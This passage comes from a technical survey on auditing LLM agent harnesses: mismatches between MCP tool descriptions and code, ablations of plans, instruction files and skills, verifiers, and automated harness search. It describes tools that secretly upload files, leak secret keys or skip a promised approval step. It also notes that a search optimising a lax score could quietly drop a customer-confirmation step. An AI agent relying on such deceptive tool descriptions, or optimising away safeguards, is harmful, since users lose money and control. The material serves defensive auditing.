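5. **Arbitrate.** If both answers carry the same label, DCIChecker accepts it. Otherwise, a third query presents both explanations and asks for a final decision. This also happens when both answers report an inconsistency but name different subtypes.

The arbitration prompt tells the model to disregard trivial complaints, so the model's own judgement partly determines what counts as an inconsistency.

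Following calls three levels deep usually covers a project's own code. At the third level, only 4.7% of the further calls led to more local functions, while 43.3% led to external libraries, which DCIChecker does not follow. If `issue_refund` relied on a payment company's library, DCIChecker would read the call to the library but not the code that deducts the £4.

DCIChecker asks two questions because a model tends to go along with what a question suggests. If asked whether a description and its code agree, the model accepts the pair unless the mismatch is obvious, but if asked whether they conflict, it treats harmless details as suspicious. Shi and colleagues measured this on 400 real pairs. Human reviewers judged 197 of them inconsistent and 203 consistent. *Precision* is the share of flagged pairs that really are inconsistent, and *recall* is the share of inconsistent pairs that the method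 flags. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Inconsistent pairs found (of 197) | False alarms (of 203) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do they agree?" only | 93 | 4 | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| "Do they conflict?" only | 197 | 53 | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 192 | 8 | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The first question alone missed more than half of the real inconsistencies. It found 91.8% of those in a second test set, made up of 280 false pairs that a model had produced by altering good ones, with human experts picking the best versions. A team that tested a single prompt only on artificial mismatches would therefore greatly overestimate how many real ones it catches. On this second set, the full method caught 26 of 40 ambiguity cases and at least 38 of 40 for every other subtype.

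The 97.5% recall also overstates how well DCIChecker would do in ordinary use. Half of the 400 real pairs were ones it had flagged, but it flags only about one description in nine. Reviewers found five inconsistencies among the 200 unflagged pairs. If that rate holds for all 15,123 unflagged descriptions in the full survey, DCIChecker missed about 380 inconsistencies and correctly flagged about 1,830, a recall of about 83%. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only five misses, and the 95% interval for the miss rate gives a recall of about 68% to 92%.

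### How common the mismatches are

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. It flagged 1,907 tools (9.93%), spread across 775 servers (35.00%). The 19,200 tools include 2,170 that had no description, possibly because their developers did not realise that the docstring would become the description. DCIChecker flagged 11.20% of the 17,030 tools that it could compare with a description. Correcting for the errors in the reviewed sample would raise that share to about 13%.

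Mismatched functionality made up 75.2% of the cases and undeclared side effects 24.8%. Overclaiming was the most common subtype, with 35.4% of all cases. Shi and colleagues suggest that many developers describe features they hope to add. Only 183 servers had three or more inconsistent tools, but they accounted for 60.3% of all cases. In servers with several inconsistent tools, about two thirds of those tools shared the server's most common subtype. An auditor who finds one overclaim should therefore check the server's other tools for the same fault.

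In a larger survey of 10,240 servers, Li, Ma and colleagues report a similar figure. Their program, MCPDiff, found substantial mismatches between documentation and code in about 13% of servers. The two surveys agree less than these figures suggest, because they measure different things. MCPDiff compares a whole server's code with files such as its README, which may never be shown to the model. It checks for undisclosed functions, and found one trading server whose documentation omitted the functions for placing and cancelling orders. It ignores features that the documentation promises but the code lacks, which are the most common subtype in the other survey.

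For the practical consequences, Shi and colleagues examined individual tools by hand:

- A tool that claims to give weather forecasts queries exchange rates, so an agent that calls it for a forecast fails at its task.
- A tool that claims to convert PDF files locally uploads them to an external service.
- A tool that claims only to repeat a message adds a secret key from the server's settings to its reply.
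- A tool that claims to return a document's text also saves a file at each call, which gradually fills the disk.
- A tool for placing orders on a financial exchange promises that the user will have to approve each order, but its code submits the order directly.

The last case is the most serious for an agent's planning, because the false sentence gives the agent a reason to skip a precaution. If an agent read in the description of `issue_refund` that the customer would confirm the amount before payment, it could reasonably decide not to ask. The claim about orders may have been true where the developer tested it, since some harnesses request approval before they run a tool. Shi and colleagues inferred these consequences from the code and did not measure how often they occur.

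Some people write misleading descriptions on purpose, but a mismatch by itself is no evidence of intent.

### How ordinary maintenance produces mismatches

Bug reports show how a description and a tool can drift apart without anyone intending it. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, started from 3,282 bug reports in 279 projects that provide MCP servers. They used topic clustering and a keyword search to find 407 reports that concerned MCP itself, then labelled those by hand. Some reports described more than one fault, and the final taxonomy contains 419 labels in five categories:

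- how the server defines and runs its tools (133)
- how the server works with the host, MCP's term for the application that runs the agent (120)
- the server's own installation and settings (115)
- documentation (29)
- general programming errors (22).

Several of the taxonomy's smaller groups of faults relate to false descriptions, though most of the faults it covers do not. In 14 cases, a tool's declared parameters did not match the inputs it received, and seven more involved mismatched or outdated interfaces. Another 16 concerned registration, the step that makes a tool visible to the agent. In one project, a developer had moved a tool to a new registration system but left the old code in place, so the tool appeared twice. In another, the documentation marked login details as optional when the server could not work without them.

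In five cases, a tool logged an operation as successful even though it did not have the intended effect. If such a tool also reports success to the agent, both the description and the result mislead the agent, and nothing in its history would give it a reason to try again.

A description can also stop working even if the server hasn't changed. One host application stopped accepting a certain type of schema after an update, which made every tool on an unchanged server invalid. Rechecking descriptions only when the server's code changes would miss this.

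These counts probably understate the problem, because they come from closed reports in fairly popular Python projects and include only faults that somebody noticed and reported. Users will soon complain about a tool that crashes on a valid input, but they may not notice a refund that is £4 short. Taraghi and colleagues also surveyed 41 practitioners, and about 65% of those who answered the question had encountered documentation faults. The sample is small, and people who have had trouble may be more likely to reply.

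### Running the tool

An auditor can read a tool's code or run the tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and record what it does. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, built a toolkit that does both. It searches the code for risky patterns, then starts the server in a container, sends it test inputs and logs its file access, network connections and calls to the operating system. The sandbox run flagged all nine deliberately vulnerable servers in their test, while the code search flagged the two written in Python but none of the seven in JavaScript.

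This result is weaker evidence about the two approaches than it seems. The code search failed on JavaScript because it did not yet support the language. All nine servers were vulnerable, so the experiment could not measure how often the sandbox run raises false alarms. Five servers with different flaws received the same risk score, 60.7, so the monitor may have been reacting to something that any such server does. The toolkit also looks for risky capabilities in general and does not check whether a tool's behaviour matches its description.

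Reading code can also miss a tool altogether. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes a program that extracts tool names from code. To check it, its developers set up the servers from 100 projects and compared its results with the tools the servers offered. The program found every tool in the JavaScript and TypeScript projects but only 94% of those in the Python projects. An auditor can avoid this gap by requesting the tool list from a running server, as a client would.

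To test a description by running the tool, the auditor needs an expected result. For `issue_refund`, the shop could refund a £38 order in the payment company's test system and check how much the card receives. If it receives only £34, the test has exposed the fee, even if the payment company's code deducts it. But running the tool shows its behaviour only for the inputs and conditions the auditor tries, so this one refund would not reveal that the tool treats orders above £500 differently. Someone reading the code might see that at once.

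An auditor can sometimes check a tool without knowing the right answer in advance, by comparing runs whose results should be related in a known way. For example, if `lookup_order` returns the same record for two different order numbers, it is probably ignoring its input. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) checks the tools in agents' test environments by executing them, and some of its rules resemble metamorphic tests.

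According to the same study, either the description or the code may be wrong. A test can show that customers receive £4 less than the amount in the description, but only the shop can decide whether to correct the description or stop charging the fee.

### Contracts and versions

Tests of this kind are easier to automate if the tool's requirements are written as a *contract*, a programming term for a set of conditions that software can check. *Soteria* (2026), a system for verifying agents' plans, gives each tool a contract consisting of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. For `issue_refund`, the precondition could be that the order exists and arrived within the past thirty days. The postcondition could be that the refund in the tool's output equals the order's price.

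*ToolGate* (2026) applies contracts while the agent is working. It checks the precondition before running a tool and the postcondition before accepting the result. Because the tool has already run by the second check, rejecting the result keeps false information out of the agent's later decisions but does not undo what the tool did, such as taking money out of the shop's account.

A postcondition on outputs also misses side effects. If a tool reports a refund of £38 but the customer receives £34, the output still satisfies the postcondition. The same is true of a file search that returns the right files but also uploads each query. To catch these cases, the check must use evidence other than the tool's output, such as the payment company's records or a log of network traffic.

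*Contract2Tool* (2026) uses a model to generate contracts that list what each tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is, and then converts the entries to a fixed vocabulary. This saves labour, but a contract generated from a false description can repeat the error and make it look more authoritative. The contract also cannot include an effect that the vocabulary has no term for.

Contracts can also cover advice such as "Use only after lookup_order". *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three levels of assurance for a constraint. A *prompt-only* constraint exists only as text. With a *code-checked* constraint, the program tests the value and rejects or repairs any violation. The model cannot violate a *capability-bound* constraint because it lacks the means to do so. The shop could reach the third level by leaving `issue_refund` off the tool list until the agent has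 looked up the order.

All of these checks apply to a tool only as it was when it was checked. *ToolContractGate* (2026) addresses later changes by tying each contract to a version of the tool's specification. At startup, the system computes a SHA-256 fingerprint of the specification file (a short code that changes if any part of the file changes) and compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version. It then runs ten checks on every request, including checks of permissions, inputs and declared side effects. In "shadow mode", it records which calls it would have blocked but lets them all through, so a team can find mistakes in a contract before enforcing it.

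The fingerprint covers only the specification, however, so it doesn't detect changes to the tool's code. If the payment company raised its fee from £4 to £6, the specification of `issue_refund` would still match its fingerprint. If the server runs on the shop's own machines, the shop can also fingerprint the code and refuse to load a version that nobody has reviewed. It can't do this for a remote server because it doesn't have the code.

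Changes to the description itself are easier to detect. However, according to the blog post *Your Tool Descriptions Are an Instruction Channel the Model Obeys* (tianpan.co, 2026), most MCP clients fetch the tool definitions once, when they load, and do not check whether the server later changes them. A harness could store a fingerprint of each description and request a new review when the description changes.

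Shi and colleagues recommend that public registries of MCP servers also check descriptions before publishing a tool. A registry could reject clear mismatches, require developers to list side effects in a standard format, and show users whether a tool has passed. This would stop many faults before they reached any agent and spare each team from repeating the same review. But as with the shop's own review, the operator of a remote tool can change the code the day after a registry approves it. The shop would have to repeat its £38 test refund at intervals, and could still miss a change that affected only some orders or lasted only a few hours.

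## Testing written plans and other parts of the harness

An agent with accurate tool descriptions still has to decide which tools to use and in what order, so developers often add a written plan. For damaged goods, the shop's staff might instruct the agent to look up the order, check the delivery date, ask the customer to confirm the amount, and then issue the refund. The obvious way to test the plan is an *ablation*, which means removing it, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the agent's success rates with and without it.

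Comparing an agent's performance with and without its written plan doesn't isolate the effect of the plan's content, because removing the plan also shortens the prompt and takes out a block of text whose heading marks it as important. A model's output can shift when its prompt gets longer, whatever the extra text contains. If the agent succeeds in 50% of cases with the plan and 42% without it, the eight-point difference could come from the plan's content, the extra text, or both.

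A sham plan of the same length and format as the real one separates these explanations, as the sham control did in the paired test of tool descriptions. If the agent succeeds in 43% of cases with the sham, the real plan's content accounts for about seven of the eight points. If it succeeds in 49%, almost any text of that length would have done nearly as well.

### Placebo thoughts in ReAct prompts

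An early experiment of this kind examined ReAct, a 2022 prompting method in which a model alternates written thoughts with actions. The prompt includes two solved examples that show the format. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested ReAct with four models on AlfWorld, a text game with six types of household chore.

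One test replaced the helpful thoughts in the examples with a placebo, a stock phrase unrelated to the chore that prompt writers use to encourage reasoning. Another test kept the thoughts but took both examples from a different type of chore.

| Model | Original prompt | Placebo thoughts | Examples of another chore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 30.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 41.0% | 5.2% |
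| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 36.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 30.0% | 6.6% |

Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct's success does not come from the content of the thoughts. Results from the three OpenAI models support this, but Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four with the original prompt, fell from 34 successes in 60 tasks to 18. Prompt writers use phrases like the placebo because they can improve a model's answers, so the placebo may have had an effect of its own.

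The last column gives a clearer result. The six types of chore share up to 80% of their actions, yet every model failed almost every time when the examples showed a different type. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two. These models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents, but it is still worth testing a plan on cases that differ from the ones its author had in mind.

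### A plan against shuffled words

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, ran a sham-controlled test of handwritten plans, one for each task, on the retail tasks of *τ²-bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*. The plan for a customer exchanging a water bottle and a desk lamp has eight steps and names the right tool for six of them. The sham for the same task consists of words from the shop's rulebook in random order, such as "Each user should The payment if all it the requests". Both texts have 95 words, and the harness inserted each one in the same labelled block when the agent processed the customer's first message.

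The main analysis covers four models and 23 tasks, with up to three attempts per task. Zhang and colleagues paired each attempt with the plan to the attempt with the sham that had the same model, task and attempt number, which gave 265 pairs. With $Y=1$ for a success and $Y=0$ for a failure, their estimate is the average difference within pairs:

$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{265}\sum_{c=1}^{265}\big(Y_c^{\text{plan}}-Y_c^{\text{sham}}\big)=0.0717$$

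The plans raised success by 7.17 percentage points, or 19 more successes in 265 attempts. The 90% interval runs from 1.15 to 13.36 points. Zhang and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

Another comparison, between the sham and no added text, tests whether shuffled words confuse the agent, which would make the real plan look better than it is. The agents did 1.89 points better with the sham (interval −3.45 to 7.09). The sham therefore shows no sign of hurting performance, although the interval doesn't exclude a loss of a few points.

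Most of the benefit came from complex tasks. The plans raised success by 13.0 points among tasks that needed more actions than the median, compared with 2.1 points among the others. Zhang and colleagues tried three measures of complexity, but all three divided the tasks into the same two groups, so they amount to a single exploratory comparison. The result fits the idea that a plan helps more when there are more steps to get wrong.

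The average is less reliable than it first appears. The table shows each model's gain over the sham and the pooled gain without that model, both in percentage points with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Pairs | Gain over sham | Corrected p-value | Pooled gain without this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 | 13.43 (1.49 to 24.64) | 0.32 | 5.05 (−2.02 to 11.79) |
| Doubao Pro | 69 | 4.35 (−7.25 to 15.94) | 1.0 | 8.16 (1.58 to 15.15) |
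| Kimi 32k | 69 | −1.45 (−11.59 to 8.70) | 1.0 | 10.20 (4.02 to 16.67) |
| Qwen Turbo | 60 | 13.33 (5.00 to 21.67) | 0.086 | 5.37 (−1.49 to 12.56) |

Testing several models makes it more likely that one will produce a striking result by chance. After the p-values are corrected for this, no single model shows a significant gain. The pooled 90% interval includes zero if either DeepSeek or Qwen is left out. With both included, a 95% interval would be about a fifth wider and, if the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical, would just reach zero. Zhang and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance with an independent service.

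A model's success rate without a plan does not explain whether it benefited from one. Qwen and Kimi both succeeded in about one task in ten without a plan, but of the two, only Qwen did better with the supplied plans. Qwen also did 17 points better with plans it wrote itself than with the sham plan, while the other three models tended to do worse with their own plans than with the supplied ones.

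### What the author of the plan knew

The study's most important gap is that Zhang and colleagues have no record of what the person who wrote the plans knew at the time. If the writer had seen how each conversation would go, the experiment measured the value of that knowledge as well as the value of planning.

The plan for the bottle and the lamp may include details taken from the benchmark's hidden description of the customer. One step calls for a brighter lamp, powered by mains, batteries or USB, in that order of preference. Another covers what to do if the customer revises the request. Staff at a real shop could not know a customer's taste in lamps before she mentioned it. Zhang and colleagues used software to check the plans for forbidden field names and long passages copied from hidden parts of the tasks, but this check would not catch a paraphrase.

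An auditor can avoid the problem by controlling what a plan's author sees. The shop could give an employee the rulebook, the tool descriptions and each customer's first message, withhold the rest of the conversation, and save everything she received with the finished plan. If plans written this way still beat the sham plan, advance knowledge of the conversation cannot explain the difference.

### What a sham should preserve

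Shuffled words match a plan's length and packaging but not its readability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, so their 7.17 points could include some benefit from reading any orderly list of steps. A more demanding sham is a sensible plan for the wrong task. The shop's auditor could use four versions of the prompt for the kettle complaint:

| Added text | Same length | Readable steps | Right task |
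|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Shuffled words from the rulebook | Yes | No | No |
| Plan for changing a delivery address | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan for refunding damaged goods | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing neighbouring rows then isolates one property at a time. However, an agent may follow the address plan and do worse than it would with no plan, which would exaggerate the value of the refund plan. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) gives the same warning about its own length control, since unrelated instructions can change what a model does. Including both shams helps detect this problem. If the agent does much worse with the address plan than with shuffled words, the address plan is misleading it.

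Other recent experiments use placebos that preserve different properties. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) tests coding instructions based on the ideas of the philosopher Karl Popper. It compares the full text with a version that keeps only the labels and with inert text of equal length, and it recommends the length-matched placebo as a default control. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tests whether models can repair their own code from error reports. Its placebos either remove the useful details of an error or pair the task with another task's error.

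Prompt length can also distort measurements of what happens inside a model. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) examines how worked examples in a prompt shift a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. After a random-text control removed the effect of prompt length, larger shifts went with better results on one task (a rank correlation of 0.65), contrary to the hypothesis that larger shifts distort the model's processing and so make its answers worse.

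### Instruction files for coding agents

Software developers give coding agents plans and advice in files called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. A typical file describes the project's layout, its build and test commands, and the team's conventions. More than 60,000 public projects include one.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and on 138 new tasks from 12 smaller projects whose developers had written such a file. The agents worked without a file, with a model-generated one and, in the smaller projects, with the developers' own.

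Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points in the well-known projects and 2 points in the smaller ones, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between developers' and models' files, about 4.4 points, has a p-value of 0.038, but this is not corrected for the four comparisons that Gloaguen and colleagues made. The effect on cost is much clearer, with model-written files making the agents 20% to 23% more expensive to run on average.

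The files substantially changed how the agents worked. Agents used the Python tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more of the code. The project overviews did not help them reach the relevant files sooner. An auditor who measured only success would have found almost no effect, so an ablation should also count actions.

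Gloaguen and colleagues did not include a sham file. They did check whether longer files had a different effect and found no significant relation.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment with Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its attempts without a context file and 55.6% with the file in its prompt. Codex passed 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. In a third arrangement, the agents could look things up in a set of wiki pages, and Claude Code passed 55.6% and Codex 52.9%.

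These results don't rule out that the file helps. There were only 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, and Khatri calculates that the design would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Further attempts at the same tasks would add little, because the agents always solved some tasks and never solved others, with or without a file. Only borderline tasks, which an agent solves on some attempts but not others, can reveal an effect, and they differ between agents. Of the 15 tasks both agents attempted, six were borderline for exactly one of them.

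Khatri also found that a warning about slow tests may change how an agent works. One project's file warned that its full set of tests takes over 20 minutes, a fact that an agent cannot easily guess from the code. With the warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished in 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri looked for the effect after seeing the results.

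### Skills written by people and by models

Developers can also package advice as *skills*, folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts or templates, that an agent opens when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that people had selected or written for 87 tasks in eight fields, using 18 combinations of model and harness. With the skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

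This effect is far larger than either study of instruction files found, perhaps partly because of the choice of fields. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering, where models have seen more relevant material in training. Task selection may also have inflated the average, because SkillsBench rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between conditions. The comparison was with no skill at all, so the average also includes any effect of the extra text.

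Compared with using no skills, skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points in the three combinations where the team tried them, while human-curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some agents never opened the skills they had written. In other cases, writing the skills took effort that the task needed, or the skills contained errors stated with confidence.

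This doesn't show that models write worse skills than people in general. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills after seeing the task and used them immediately. A model might do better if it wrote a skill in advance from many past transcripts and had time to revise it. A fair comparison would give people and models the same source material and the same amount of time, then test both sets of skills on tasks neither had seen.

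Good skills can also lose much of their value in a large collection. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) mixes curated skills with distracting ones, then makes agents search among 34,000 skills. Performance falls at each step, partly because agents often fail to open a suitable skill even when it is directly available. In SkillsBench, by contrast, agents usually found the relevant skills. An audit should therefore log which skills an agent opened, because a skill it never read needs a different fix from one that gave bad advice.

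*Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) rewrites 88 skill documents in four styles, ranging from general principles to checklists, to test the effect of a skill's wording separately from the effect of having the skill at all. It checks each version against a list of essential content to make sure the version keeps the facts of the original and adds no unsupported ones. The shop could use the same method to find out whether its agent needs detailed steps or only the rule behind them.

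### Several parts at once

In a separate set of retail runs, Zhang and colleagues tested a *verifier*, a second call to the agent's own model after the conversation ends. The verifier reads up to eight recent messages and decides whether to accept the result. They also tested a full harness with plans, verification, memory, repair and tool-use rules. A "false pass" is a wrong result that the system accepts as finished.

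| Harness | Runs | Success | False passes | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added parts | 235 | 37.9% | 58.3% | $0.014 |
| Plan | 237 | 48.1% | 50.2% | $0.014 |
| Verifier | 229 | 40.2% | 21.0% | $0.016 |
| Full harness | 142 | 35.9% | 18.3% | $0.074 |

The verifier rejected 83 of 137 wrong results, but also 16 of 92 correct ones. It runs after the agent has finished, so it can only stop the shop from relying on the result, not improve the agent's work or reverse a mistaken refund.

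Whether a plan or a verifier is worth more depends on what a false pass costs. Zhang and colleagues calculate the net value of an added part as

$$NV=V\,\Delta P+L\,\Delta F-\Delta C$$

where $V$ is the value of a success, $L$ the loss from a false pass, $\Delta P$ the increase in the success rate, $\Delta F$ the reduction in the false-pass rate, and $\Delta C$ the extra cost. In tasks that change the database, averaged over several values of $V$, the plan is worth more than the verifier if a false pass costs $2 ($1.97 against $1.53 per run). If a false pass costs $200, the verifier is worth $97 and the plan $35.

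The full harness included the plans but succeeded less often than the plans alone. This comparison is rough because the numbers of runs differ. Even with a precise comparison, an auditor would have to test the parts in combination to find out which of the others cancelled the plans' benefit.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

In a *factorial* ablation, the auditor runs every combination of parts. Two parts give four combinations, and each further part doubles the number. Suppose the shop tests a plan and a memory of earlier conversations, and its agent succeeds at these rates:

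| | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| **No plan** | 40% | 44% |
| **Plan** | 50% | 48% |

The plan adds 10 points without memory but only 4 with it. Memory adds 4 points without the plan but subtracts 2 with it. A *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, averages a part's contributions over every order of adding the parts. The plan's share is (10 + 4)/2 = 7 points, and memory's is (4 − 2)/2 = 1 point. These sum to the full system's 8-point gain.

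For $n$ parts, where $N$ is the set of all parts and $v(S)$ is the success rate with only the parts in $S$, the value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$.

In the shop's example, memory has a positive Shapley value, but removing it from the full system raises success from 48% to 50%. The Shapley value divides the credit for the whole system, while the decision to remove memory depends only on the two cells in the bottom row of the table. A team that kept every part with a positive Shapley value would therefore keep memory, even though it makes the agent worse.

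For that decision, the shop would also need nearly 10,000 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 48% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level.

### All 32 combinations of five parts

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) reports a full factorial ablation, which tests every combination of five common parts: planning instructions, tools, memory, a format for reasoning, and reflection after each step. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered 100 HotpotQA questions that require facts from more than one article. The score, F1, measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

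Over ten repetitions, the agent averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five parts. The Shapley values, from a single repetition of all 32 combinations, were 0.177 for tools, 0.028 for the reasoning format, 0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. The planning instructions therefore lowered this agent's score on average. They gave generic advice on gathering information, unlike the task-specific plans that Zhang and colleagues tested.

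The high Shapley value for tools is partly an artefact of Liu's setup, in which the tool instructions include the command for submitting an answer. An agent without them can neither search nor submit an answer properly, so the value measures the effect of losing both.

The presence or absence of tools alone explains about 86% of the variation among the 32 scores, as calculated from the published data. Liu reports that simply adding up the effects of all five parts explains 92%, and concludes that developers can assess each part independently. Because tools account for most of that 92%, the close fit is little evidence of how the other four parts affect one another.

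Liu gives examples in which the same part helps one agent and hurts another. Adding the reasoning format to an agent with only tools lowered F1 from 0.284 to 0.217, while adding it to an agent that also had planning and reflection raised F1 from 0.160 to 0.254. However, the agent that scored 0.254 averaged only 0.170 over ten repetitions, so much of the apparent reversal could be chance.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a different combination worked best. The agent answered 43% of problems correctly with tools, the reasoning format and reflection, compared with 24% with all five parts and 22% with tools alone. The published scores contradict Liu's argument that a developer who added one part at a time would stop at tools and miss the best combination. Adding reflection to tools raises accuracy to 33%, and then adding the reasoning format raises it to 43%.

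The experiment also includes a length control, but its result is hard to interpret. Agents with meaningless padding scored 0.02 to 0.03, far below agents with real parts. That is also below the 0.047 of an agent with no parts, which suggests that the padding replaced the tool instructions too. A better test would keep the tools and pad the prompt to the length of the other four parts. If that agent's score also fell from 0.233 to about 0.177, the extra length would be enough to explain the loss.

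Interference seems to weaken in more capable models. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the best combination scored 0.441 and the full set 0.372, a difference that could be due to chance. For Claude Haiku 4.5, all but one of the tested combinations scored nearly the same. Frontier models may show even less interference on questions like these, which allow only four steps. Planning and memory may be more useful on long tasks.

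Shapley values can also divide credit among an agent's tools. *AgentSHAP* (2025) runs an agent on the same request with different sets of tools and compares each response with the agent's response when it has all of them. The refund agent's three tools have only eight subsets, but the 15 shop tools in *τ-bench* have 32,768, so the method estimates the values from a random sample of subsets.

AgentSHAP scores similarity to the agent's usual response, so it measures a tool's influence rather than its usefulness. If `issue_refund` leads the agent to make a wrong payment, the tool still gets a high value because the response would be different without it. Removing a tool also removes both its description and its function, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

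### One model with two harnesses

Changing the harness can greatly change even a frontier model's score. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported September 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve without special knowledge. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. These features help determine which earlier material the model can still see during a long task.

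The gap shows that Astra's score depends heavily on the harness and that the model could do better than 62.7%. The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the foundation treats it as the like-for-like figure.

The higher score can't be split into 37.2 points from the harness and 62.7 from the model, because the lower score also came from a model in a harness, and a weaker model might gain very little from the same features. *The Next Web* nevertheless headlined its report "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model". Separating the two contributions would require running at least two models with both harnesses, which may be impossible if the features only work with OpenAI's models.

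It is also unclear from the two scores which feature of the adapter caused the difference. The adapter might preserve facts that the Standard harness discards, allow the model to reason for longer, or match a format used in Astra's training. Researchers could turn off one feature at a time and record how many tokens the agent used. They could also test a sham version that keeps the same amount of earlier text but selects it at random. If Astra still scored close to 100%, the amount of text would matter more than the selection.

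### Harnesses that programs write

Finding the best harness by hand takes many experiments, so researchers have begun to automate the search. *Meta-Harness* (2026) gives a coding agent access to the source code, scores and transcripts of every harness already tried. The agent looks for causes of failure and writes a new harness, which the system tests before the cycle repeats. The search can change any part of the harness code, including what the model reads and when.

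*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) makes changes to the harness easier to trace. Each editable part has its own file, so the system can reverse a single edit. The agent that proposes an edit must also predict its effects, and the system compares the prediction with the next round of results. An auditor therefore has a dated reason for each change and a test of that reason, which handwritten prompts rarely have.

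People still direct the search by choosing the model, the test cases, the score, the files that the program may edit, the starting harness and the budget. Suppose the shop used the score from *τ-bench*, which does not penalise an agent for skipping the customer's confirmation. Because of that choice of score, a search could remove the confirmation step to shorten the conversation without anyone having decided to drop it.

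Searching over many harnesses also makes lucky results more likely. If twenty harnesses all have a true success rate of 50% and each is tested on 100 separate cases, the best will score about 59% by chance. The shop should therefore set aside cases that the search never uses and report the winner's score on those.

Automatic search needs its own control, because trying many versions can help even if the program learns nothing from its failures. *Form, Not Content?* handles a similar problem by allowing the same number of outputs with and without feedback. For a harness search, the control would be a program that proposes the same number of harnesses without access to transcripts or scores, with the best one then selected in the same way. Only an advantage over this control is evidence that the search program made good use of the transcripts.

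A recorded reason for an edit can also be wrong. A program might add a reminder to check delivery dates and correctly predict fewer late refunds, but the number might fall because the longer prompt led the agent to look up more orders. The auditor can test this by replacing the reminder in the finished harness with sham text of the same length and counting the late refunds again.

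## Action priors built into the decision rule

Plans, skills and reminders affect an agent only through what the model reads. A harness can also change the agent's choice afterwards, through the action weights $w(a,s)$ introduced in the first section. Designers set these weights by hand or calculate them from an estimate of how well each action will turn out.

### Lists, priors and projection rules

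A *hard restriction* is a list of permitted actions, such as a tool list that omits `issue_refund` until the agent has looked up the order. A *soft prior* gives each action a probability, so the agent favours some actions but can still take the others. A *projection rule* turns free text into an action that the software can execute. If the model writes "I'll check what she bought", the rule might produce `lookup_order(4471)`.

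| | What a person writes | What a model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Hard restriction | The list, or the code that generates it for each situation | Only the choice among the remaining actions |
| Soft prior | The prompt and scoring method, or sometimes the probabilities themselves | Usually the probabilities |
| Projection rule | The mapping, for example by keyword or by similarity to a tool's name | The free text, and sometimes the measure of similarity |

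The probabilities in a prior can come from different sources, which the term "prior" does not specify. In *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a study of web agents, the prior can come from a language model, from human knowledge, or from workflows that the agent learned earlier and now reads in its prompt. A prompt can also make a model more likely to call tools in general, without any explicit formula.

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) notes that the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities always gives positive numbers. So if an action has a probability of exactly zero, the restriction must come from outside the model, through a list, a mask or some other step in the harness.

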